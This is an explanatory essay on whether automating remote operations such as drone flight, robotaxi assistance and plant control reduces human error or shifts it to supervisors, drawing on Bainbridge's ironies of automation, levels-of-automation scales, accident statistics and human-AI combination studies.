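# Does more automation in remote operations increase or reduce human error?

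## Remote operation, degrees of automation and how human error is counted

Remote operation means running a vehicle, robot or plant from a place where the operator cannot sense or touch it directly. Its modern history starts around 1945, when Raymond Goertz at the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements at a distance. People now fly drones, steer undersea vehicles and tend satellites over a communication link, and do less and less of the continuous control themselves. A computer holds the course, while the person sets the goal, monitors progress and steps in when something goes wrong.

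People disagree about whether more automation reduces human error in remote operations. Some expect it to, because a person who no longer steers can't make steering errors. Others follow the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can leave the person with a harder job than before, and they expect the supervisor to make errors instead. A third group thinks the amount of automation matters less than how well engineers design it. These disagreements are partly about facts and partly about terms. "Automation" and "human error" each cover several different things, so two people can reach different conclusions about the same fleet of drones and both be right, because they are counting different things.

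### One flight under three arrangements

Take a drone that has to follow a power line for forty kilometres, photograph the pylons and come home.

In the simplest arrangement, continuous manual control, a pilot on the ground flies the aircraft by joystick. When the nose drops on the video picture, the pilot pulls back, looks again and corrects. This is harder than flying from on board. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank quotes Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, as saying that the pilot may have no idea that the aircraft has flown into hail, and cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake. Every command also travels by radio, and the link sometimes drops.

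If the drone has an autopilot, the pilot types in an altitude of 120 metres and a heading of 270 degrees, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold them. The pilot acts every minute or so and can look at something else in between.

Finally, suppose a planner has drawn the whole route the day before, with a height for each leg and a rule for what the aircraft should do if the link fails. The crew starts the flight and watches it. Crews may split this work. On Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, one pilot monitors the aircraft's systems and the other concentrates on the reconnaissance mission, as Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, describe. (Their subject is crewless ships, but they expect shore control rooms to inherit many of the problems of drone control rooms.)

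Supervisory control means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of controlling it continuously. It requires a machine that can operate by itself for at least a short time under restricted conditions. Typing in a heading is a limited form of supervisory control, while the crew of the pre-programmed flight does almost nothing but supervise. A person and a computer can share control by working on the task at the same time, or trade it by handing the task from one to the other. In a takeover, control passes back to a person, for example when the crew sees a crane that is not on the map and grabs the joystick.

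In the drone industry, a human "in the loop" makes the decisions at every stage, and a human "on the loop" oversees a machine that can act without prior approval. The industry calls a drone "out of the loop" when it flies with no human intervention. Human factors researchers use that phrase differently, to describe an operator who is supposed to be supervising but has lost track of what the process is doing.

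### Assisting a vehicle and driving it

Driverless taxis have created a remote job with even less control than a drone crew has. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering society's taxonomy of driving automation, defines the standard terms. Remote driving means performing some or all of the driving task, including braking and steering, in real time from outside the driver's position. Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the automated system continues to do all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops in front of an object that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks and the car follows it by itself.

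The robotaxi company Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants respond to requests initiated by the car's software, which can reject their advice, and that they do not continuously monitor any vehicle. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, giving the example that someone can notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. A Waymo assistant needs to be receptive to requests, whereas the pre-programmed drone's crew is supposed to be monitoring, which places a different demand on attention and can fail differently. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman sees the main danger for remote assistance in a vehicle that should have called for help but instead drives on "confused without realizing it".

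In practice, the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is blurred. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla told a US senator that its remote operators can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

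The emergency stop is harder to classify, because vocabularies define it differently. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts a safety-critical intervention from beyond line of sight as remote driving, whereas its 2022 definition covered only performing the driving task. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) describe a proposal to put the safe stop in a separate class, "remote intervention", together with releasing a car to continue and switching off its automation. They themselves would separate assistance from driving by how the vehicle's software processes what the control centre sends. So a person who presses the stop button too late has made a remote driver's error under one vocabulary but not under another. Anyone comparing error figures between countries or companies would first have to check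 how each classifies the emergency stop.

### Levels, stages and the degree of automation

The best-known scale for the amount of automation comes from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) covers searching the seabed and recovering objects from it, where murky water and signal delays make continuous remote control clumsy. Its ten levels range from a person who makes all the decisions to a computer that may not report what it did.

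| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
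| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it determines that the person should know |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

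Suppose the power-line drone has engine trouble and must land early. At level 2, the screen shows a list of fields where it could land. At level 5, the software picks a field and waits for the pilot to approve it. At level 6, it picks a field and goes there unless the pilot objects. If the pilot is distracted and doesn't respond, the drone will still go to the chosen field at level 6, but not at level 5.

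Shipping has a similar scale, which Lynch and colleagues reproduce. Under "directed" control, a ship acts only with the operator's permission. Under "delegated" control, it announces what it intends to do and gives the operator a set time to veto it. A single ship may use several levels in one voyage, so it is safer to refer to the level of a particular function at a particular moment than to the level of a vehicle.

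All ten levels concern deciding and acting, but much automation does neither. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four stages of work that a machine can take over, modelled loosely on how people process information. In *information acquisition* the machine gathers and filters data, for example by pointing the drone's camera at each pylon. In *information analysis* it combines the data into an assessment, such as a forecast that the battery will not last the return leg. In *action selection* it chooses what to do or narrows the options, and in *action implementation* it carries out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a pilot may receive a fully automatic diagnosis and still make every decision without automation.

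Researchers combine level and stage into a degree of automation. When everything else is equal, one system has a higher degree of automation than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, the same level at a later stage, or a higher level at a later stage. Each system can be described by four numbers, one for each stage in order, where 0 means no automation, 1 a low level and 2 a high level. The joystick drone is (0, 0, 0, 0). The drone with a commanded altitude and heading is (0, 0, 0, 2), because only the flying is automatic. A pre-programmed drone that also flags faults and chooses its own response to a lost link might be (1, 1, 2, 2). The degree of automation increases from each drone to the next.

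Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by degree of automation. For example, one drone might diagnose its own faults completely and leave the rest to the pilot, (0, 2, 0, 0), while another offers no diagnosis but proposes a short list of landing sites, (0, 0, 1, 0). The first has a higher level of automation, but the second automates a later stage. Ranking them would require knowing how many steps of analysis are worth one step of selection, and nobody has a scale for that. Adding up the digits does not help, because 2 means only "more than 1", not "twice as much".

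The degree of automation is therefore ordinal. For many pairs of systems, it can show which is more automated, but never by how much. The rule about later stages is also a convention, and it oddly ranks an autopilot that merely holds a heading above software that diagnoses every fault on the aircraft. This causes few problems in research, where systems that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too, but it is a reason to distrust any single figure for how automated a system is.

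### What counts as human error

On the power-line flight, a pilot who means to type 120 metres but types 12 has made a slip, because the action didn't match the intention. If the same pilot sees strong crosswinds in the forecast and decides to launch anyway, the action is intended but the decision is wrong. A crew member who does not notice that the altitude reading has frozen has missed a failure. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) divides errors more coarsely into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong decision, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act when they should have.

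An American RQ-4B Global Hawk drone crashed in North Dakota in August 2021 after its pilot omitted a step. Marchbank recounts that the ground workstation locked up fourteen hours into the flight. The drone had a stored programme for returning to base in such a case, but the pilot did not cut the ground link. The aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Air Force investigators concluded that it would have descended on a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

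Other errors happen long before anyone is on shift. A planner enters a pylon's height wrongly, a programmer mishandles a lost signal, or a mechanic fits a sensor backwards. Heinrich and colleagues list invalid software loads and incorrect coordinates set before launch among the human errors that have led to the loss of entire space missions. *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990) notes that analysts have traced major accidents to errors by designers and managers as well as operators. A more automated system contains more work done before operation begins, so any claim that automation removes human error has to account for errors in that work.

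Which error is recorded depends on where the investigator stops tracing the causes, and different people have stopped at different points for an event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody in it halted for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives these details. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

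School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) appeared two days later, and its headline mentions no cause beyond the agent's error. The US road safety regulator has treated similar events as a possible software defect. Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reported that the regulator was now examining whether that update was adequate, since most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it was complete. Staff in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked why the car followed unsafe guidance when the company maintains that its software can reject it. One could also ask how the company trains its assistants. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training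 and Human Factors* (2026) gave the industry new guidance on this in August.

None of these stopping places is obviously wrong. The agent did give a wrong answer, but people also designed a system in which one wrong answer was enough to release the car. Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the search for an accident's causes depends on a pragmatic stop-rule. The chain of events has no natural beginning, so the analyst works backwards until reaching something familiar that looks like an explanation, or something that a known remedy would fix. A person at the controls is often both.

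Hindsight makes this worse. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how knowing the outcome affects the attribution of error. If the car in Austin had rejected the agent's answer and waited, the answer would still have been wrong, but quite possibly nobody outside the company would have heard of it. Accident records contain the errors that weren't caught, and automation can change how many errors are caught without changing how many errors people make.

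Lynch and colleagues argue that an investigation should start from human error but never use it as the explanation. This is sound advice for preventing accidents, but it makes operator error hard to count. An investigator who follows it far enough will attribute every operator's error to training, display design or management, and will count none against the operators. To compare two systems, investigators must stop tracing causes at the same point for both, even if the choice of that point is somewhat arbitrary.

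### Count, share and rate

Even with the labels settled, people quote three different numbers for human error. The count is the number of accidents that investigators attribute to human error. The human-error share is that count as a fraction of all accidents, and the human-error rate is the count per unit of exposure, such as 100,000 flight hours. A hypothetical drone operator, before and after automating its fleet, shows how much these measures can diverge.

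| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Accidents from all causes | 50 | 45 |
| Accidents attributed to human error (count) | 20 | 27 |
| Human-error share | 40% | 60% |
| Human-error rate per 100,000 hours | 20 | 9 |

Critics of automation can accurately report that human-error accidents rose by a third and now make up most of the total, while supporters can accurately report that the chance of such an accident in any given hour fell by more than half. The count rose because the operator flew three times as much. The share of accidents due to human error is *h* / (*h* + *m*), where *h* is the rate of human-error accidents and *m* the rate of all others. It rose because the machines improved faster than the people did, with *h* falling from 20 to 9 and *m* from 30 to 6. Fitting a worse engine could lower the share by raising *m*. The share alone therefore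 doesn't show whether people are making more errors or fewer, but analysts may be tempted to publish it because they can calculate it from the accident files alone, while a rate also requires the flight hours.

Rates can also mislead, because they depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose crews cause an accident on one landing in a thousand. A fleet making one-hour flights will have 100 landing accidents per 100,000 hours, and a fleet making twenty-hour flights will have 5, though the crews land equally badly. It therefore makes sense to count landing errors per landing. Remote assistance errors should probably be counted per request, but all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey surveyed refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo does publish its weekly mileage, which was more than four million miles in February 2026. That figure can be used to calculate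 incidents per mile, but not how often an assistant gives a wrong answer.

An error rate also depends on whose errors are counted. If the pre-programmed drone hits a pylon because the planner entered the wrong height, the crew on shift may have done nothing wrong, and a register that lists pilot errors but not planning errors will show an improvement. The rate also averages the long periods when the automation works with the short ones when it has failed, and people may do better in one and worse in the other. An error that makes a drone scrape a fence counts the same as one that brings it down in a street.

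The question is whether a higher degree of automation for the same remote task lowers the rate of human errors that cause harm. Any answer has to specify which errors it covers (slips, wrong decisions, missed failures or faults built in earlier) and whether it includes only those made by the operator on shift or also those made by designers, programmers and maintainers. It also has to state how serious the harm was and the exposure over which the errors were counted, in hours, landings or requests.

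## The case that more automation means fewer human errors

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an electric air taxi that will carry passengers with no pilot on board and none on the ground. A flight supervisor watches from a ground station that has no traditional flight controls. If something unusual happens, the supervisor sends a new command and the aircraft carries it out by itself. Wisk argues in *Autonomous Flight* that replacing people with reliable automation in the direct work of flying creates "a safer system".

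The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reasoned similarly in August 2025, when it proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the industry increasingly depends on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safety, partly because drones have nobody on board to keep the flight safe. Under the proposal, flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems. Many operators objected that this effectively rules out manual flying, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026.

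When Uber was planning an air taxi network, it argued that pilot error is a leading cause of deaths and that operators would therefore want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible". The NASA assessment *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) quotes this passage to dispute it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also presents autonomy as a way to reduce risk, but as the next step in aviation rather than a replacement for pilots.

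### Fewer actions, fewer errors

Every action gives a person a chance to make an error. Suppose the pilot of the power-line drone makes *n* control inputs during a flight and gets each one wrong with probability *p*. The expected number of errors is *n* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 400 joystick inputs and an error rate of one in a thousand, about a third of flights will contain an error. If an autopilot cuts the inputs to 40, only about 4% will. These numbers are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Simple automation is enough, since an autopilot that only holds a heading removes hundreds of small corrections.

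Automation can prevent more errors in remote operation because flying by hand is harder from the ground. If the link takes half a second each way, the pilot sees the nose drop half a second late, and the correction arrives half a second after the pilot makes it. By then a gust may have lifted the nose again, and the correction makes things worse. The camera shows only part of the scene, and the pilot feels none of the aircraft's motion. An autopilot on board reads the aircraft's own sensors without waiting for the link. The link still delays a supervisor's command to climb to 120 metres, but a second's delay rarely matters for such a command. If these handicaps triple *p* to three in a thousand, removing 360 inputs prevents about one error per flight instead of one in every three flights.

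People also get tired and distracted. Lovgren, Wisk's head of autonomy and a private pilot for more than 17 years, writes in *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation* that pilots have to control the aircraft, talk to air traffic controllers, avoid other traffic and watch complex systems for faults all at once, which is tiring even for those with rigorous training. Software does not get worse as a flight goes on. Wisk says it builds its system largely from deterministic technologies, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs. Engineers can therefore replay a failure, change the software and check that the failure has gone.

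They can then send the change to every vehicle, whereas a pilot who learns from a near miss may be the only one who does. In Waymo's school bus recall, one update could reach all 3,067 vehicles, but most of the incidents that the regulator later examined happened after Waymo said the update was complete. A programmer's error can also affect a whole fleet at once, because defects are copied along with the software.

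The calculation assumes that *p*, the error rate, stays the same for the remaining actions, but it may rise because engineers tend to automate the easy actions first and leave people with the hard ones. In the example, though, the number of actions fell from 400 to 40, so the error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the gain. The main factual disagreement between this view and Bainbridge's is whether supervision raises the error rate that much.

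### When a person makes a better machine worse

Some supporters of automation go further and argue that a person whose only job is to approve or overrule the machine can still do harm. If the machine is right more often than the person, many of the person's corrections will be mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper's 370 comparisons use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

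| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

So the AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better still alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. Accepting every AI answer would have scored 73%, so the participants must have overruled right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. When the task was identifying birds and the AI was again 73% accurate, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

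Later work has mostly confirmed the loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But an update restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again. People and AI together scored *g* = −0.35 against the better of the two alone, and +0.53 against people alone. The update covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons with people alone, but only 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

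Other results, however, suggest that people can make AI more accurate, even when they do much worse alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team and little more than a third for people alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than both doctors and AI systems, because people and machines made different errors that cancelled out.

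A person is most useful when the machine is wrong, but people often fail to correct its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right, but the 5.3-point gain on items it got wrong was not statistically significant. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

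None of this evidence comes from drone supervision. In over 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, while a drone supervisor may go hours without making one. The 2026 update excluded rule-based aids, which would include much conventional automation. It also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they do in supervisory control. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that giving a person the final say tends to lower performance when the machine is better at the task and the person can't tell when it is wrong. The Austin school bus event fits this description, at least on the preliminary account, since the car had stopped before the agent's answer let it proceed.

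### The inference from "most accidents are human error"

Wisk makes a popular, much shorter version of the case. It often cites the figure that human error causes 80% of accidents in general aviation (mostly private and small-aircraft flying), and argues that by eliminating pilot error, "we're inherently making a safer system". The Air Current's *What a safety debate about self-driving cars means for self-flying aircraft* (2022) describes a Wisk white paper that contrasts today's 80% with the earliest days of flight, when mechanical failures caused 80% of accidents.

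That reversal is weaker evidence about pilots than it seems, because the human-error share also rises when machines improve. If early aircraft had 20 human-error accidents and 80 mechanical ones in a given number of flights, cutting the mechanical ones to 5 would alone raise the human-error share from 20% to 80%.

Supporters of driverless cars used a similar figure, that driver error accounts for 94% of serious crashes. The US road safety regulator published it on its website to promote automated vehicles and removed it in January 2022, partly under pressure from Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB. Accidents that involve human error usually have other contributing factors too. The Air Current cites the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The pilot flew into cloud and became disoriented, which a computer presumably would not have done. But the pilot was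 also under pressure to complete the trip and had no practical instrument routes for helicopters. Self-flying aircraft would need a redesigned low-level route system, which would also make piloted helicopters safer, so a fair test would compare self-flying and piloted aircraft in the same airspace.

The same objection applies to Lovgren's argument that aviation became safer as cockpits became more automated. Training, maintenance, airports and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so the trend cannot show how much of the gain came from automation.

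Accident files also leave out the errors and faults that people catch. Holbrook and colleagues compare this to the bombers that Abraham Wald studied in the Second World War. Wald advised adding armour where the returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not returned. Safety analysts have the opposite gap in their data, since they study crashes and know little about the flights that crews saved. Crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, according to a government and industry working group that Holbrook and colleagues cite.

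The pilots' union ALPA used this to compare crew interventions with accidents in *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024). Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident, and crews intervened on a fifth of them, or about 126,000. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there were more than 157,000 interventions for each human-error accident. The paper describes these as interventions "to keep flights safe". That overstates the crews' role, because many malfunctions would not have brought the aircraft down if the crew had done nothing, and software could have handled others.

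A better use of the figure is to ask how good the replacement has to be. Let *h* be the number of human-error accidents that removing the pilot prevents, *s* the number of accidents that pilots currently avert, *u* the fraction of those that the new software would fail to avert, and *a* the number of accidents from new kinds of failure. Removing the pilot reduces accidents only if

*h* > *s* × *u* + *a*.

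If *h* is 1 and *a* is left out for now, *s* depends on how often an intervention averts a crash. At one in a thousand, *s* is about 157, and the software must fail in fewer than one of every 157 such emergencies. At one in a hundred thousand, *s* is below 2, and even mediocre software would be good enough. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* notes that there is little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews avert, although accident statistics cite crews in over 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. NASA and the FAA therefore began measuring crews' contribution to safety in a Boeing 737 simulator.

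*a* is not zero either. The Boeing 737 Max had an automated system whose designers relied on the pilots to intervene quickly and correctly if it failed. Two of these aircraft crashed. Earlier accident records could not have included that failure because the system did not yet exist.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of automation can accept all of this and still argue that it applies only to bad automation. Pilots rescue so many flights, they argue, partly because engineers designed today's systems to hand problems back to pilots. The Air Current, otherwise critical of the industry, acknowledges that more reliable automation could make many of these interventions unnecessary.

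Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) shows what this would involve. The aircraft keeps itself stable, and humans cannot intervene in that function. It detects traffic, weather and obstacles and can avoid them without a supervisor's help. In an emergency it may choose its own landing place, and if the link fails, it follows a preset procedure. Engineers would thus automate emergency responses as well as routine flying. *Why Direct to Autonomy*, from Airbus's innovation unit Acubed, goes further. It treats the passive human backup as the weak point of partial automation and proposes skipping that stage.

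The reply is stronger for remote operations than for airliners. A pilot on the ground gets fewer warning signs and can do nothing once the link is lost, so remote pilots presumably avert fewer accidents than airline crews. Counting airline rescues would then overstate the safety lost by removing a drone's pilot. Small aircraft also crash more often than airliners, which leaves more accidents for automation to prevent.

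But Boeing's plan still relies on a human supervisor, who would be responsible for up to three aircraft, check their flight plans for hazards and be able to override their planned actions. Each of those tasks is an opportunity for error, as is every line of software that takes over a rescue. Wisk's inference therefore does not prove that automation is safer. It could still be true that engineering can make *s* × *u* + *a* smaller than *h*, but only performance in service can settle that.

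### What the view predicts

People who hold this view don't have to believe that supervisors cope well with failures, only that failures are rare enough. If *f* is the fraction of operating time in which the automation has failed, *R* the rate of harmful human errors while it works and *F* the rate while it has failed, the overall rate is

(1 − *f*) × *R* + *f* × *F*.

Suppose manual control produces 10 such errors per 100,000 hours, and automation lowers this to 2 while it works but raises it to 200 when it fails. During a failure, the supervisor then makes errors 20 times as often as a manual pilot does in ordinary flying. Automation still produces fewer errors overall if it is in a failed state less than about 4% of the time.

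| Kind of evidence | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with working automation | Errors fall as the degree of automation rises | No fall, or a fall that stops at a low degree |
| Simulator studies of failures | Any loss is too small to cancel the routine gain at realistic failure rates | A loss large enough to cancel it |
| People, machines and both compared | Where the machine is better alone, giving a person the final say lowers performance | People reliably correct the better machine |
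| Drone accident records | Automated landing lowers human-error accidents per landing, with no equal rise in other accidents | Accidents move to planning, software or supervision |
| Driverless fleet records | Fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same conditions, and fixed faults seldom return | No difference, or faults that keep returning after updates |

Accident records will show whether automation reduces human error sooner for drones than for airliners, because fatal airliner accidents are so rare. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident in ten million operations, a safety improvement could take up to six years to become visible in the statistics, and by then thousands of other things would have changed.

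## The case that automation moves errors to the person who supervises it

The case for automation assumes that people are not far more error-prone when they supervise than when they steer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives several reasons to expect people to do worse at the work that automation leaves them. The paper is mainly about process plants, which operators run from a control room, with some examples from flight decks.

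Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a statement that seems absurd but may be well founded. She describes many ironies, above all that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". She puts forward only one paradox of her own, that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone who continuously controls the process could do.

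The automation paradox, as people now use the phrase, combines two claims about the person's task. As automation becomes more capable, more depends on what the person contributes, and the automation makes that contribution harder. Neither claim is about how many accidents happen.

### The tasks that designers leave over

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the US, investigators named operator errors among the causes, and many managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove operators from such systems. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counts Bainbridge among those who explained why removing operators would make things worse.

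Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. On the power-line drone, holding an altitude and photographing each pylon are easy to program. The crew is left to deal with an unmapped crane, a farmer waving from a field or a camera that starts returning blurred pictures. They get these jobs because the jobs are hard to automate, not because people do them well. Bainbridge calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and says that designers may have thought little about how to support it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, trace such ironies to the common view of people as components of a work system.

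Automating the easy tasks can also make the hard ones harder. A pilot who has flown a drone by hand for an hour knows how it is handling in that day's wind, but a supervisor who takes over only when it reaches a crane has to fly without that knowledge.

Designers' errors can also be a major source of operating trouble. Bainbridge had no figures for this. She writes that people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish them, because some types of error get reported more readily than others and people may disagree about where an error came from.

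### Watching a machine that decides better

An operator whose plant runs automatically has to check that it is running properly. Bainbridge cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

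She concedes that manual operators may be just as bad at noticing changes in anything they are not using. A joystick pilot would soon notice a frozen altitude reading, because pulling back would no longer change it, but might well miss a slowly overheating battery.

Bainbridge considers it a more serious problem that engineers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Suppose the drone has engine trouble and selects a field to land in based on wind, battery charge, slope and nearby houses. The supervisor does not have time to repeat that calculation and can only judge whether the choice looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task" because, if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear which of the computer's decisions the person should accept.

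That goes too far, since checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A supervisor who sees children playing in the chosen field can reject it without redoing the calculation. But the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined suggest that people often wrongly overrule a machine that performs better than they do. Supporters of full automation take this as a reason to remove the person. Bainbridge expected people to stay, because automating some modes of operation costs more than it is worth and because the public would not accept high-risk systems without people in them.

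### Taking over

A skilled plant operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing around the target. The difference lies largely in judging how strongly to act and when, and these skills fade fastest without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over. The operator then has to wait and see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether a bad response comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. A delayed radio link would presumably make this harder still.

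Bainbridge argues that knowledge fades too, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. The first supervisors of automated plants had been manual operators and were still "riding on their skills", but later generations would not have those skills. A supervisor trained on a ground station like Wisk's, which has no traditional flight controls, might lack them from the start.

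An operator also needs to know the present state of the system, what it means and what will happen next, which human factors researchers call situation awareness. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. For automated cars, *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 27 seconds for a person to recover from another task before taking control. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 750 metres in that time.

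Not all of these premises apply to every remote job. A Waymo remote assistant does not monitor or drive the cars, so lapses in attention after half an hour and driving skills weakened by lack of practice don't matter much. But the assistant comes to each scene without having followed what led up to it.

Bainbridge describes supervision as one of the worst types of job because it is boring, carries great responsibility, and gives people no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities it requires. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

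### Trusting too much and too little

Those night-shift operators had working automation and declined to use it, which is a different problem from failing to watch it. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley sorted such behaviour into four patterns:

- *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions.
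- *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little.
- *Abuse* is automating functions without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with them. Designers and managers commit it, and operators do not.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. In the first, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. In the second, operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

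False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good alarm can produce many of them. Suppose an engine fault occurs on one drone flight in a thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. In 100,000 flights, there would be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. A crew that learned to ignore the alarm would be right about ten times out of eleven. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often overlook how rare the fault is when setting an alarm's sensitivity. If the crew then ignored a true alarm, its error would have begun with the designer's oversight.

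Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This adds to Bainbridge's account by showing that managers can contribute to the operator's errors. Urging supervisors to trust the machine less is therefore a poor remedy, since it may only replace misuse with disuse.

### Endsley's conundrum

Mica Endsley, who developed much of the research on situation awareness, extended Bainbridge's argument in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She argued that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know critical information and be able to take over when necessary. She calls this the automation conundrum.

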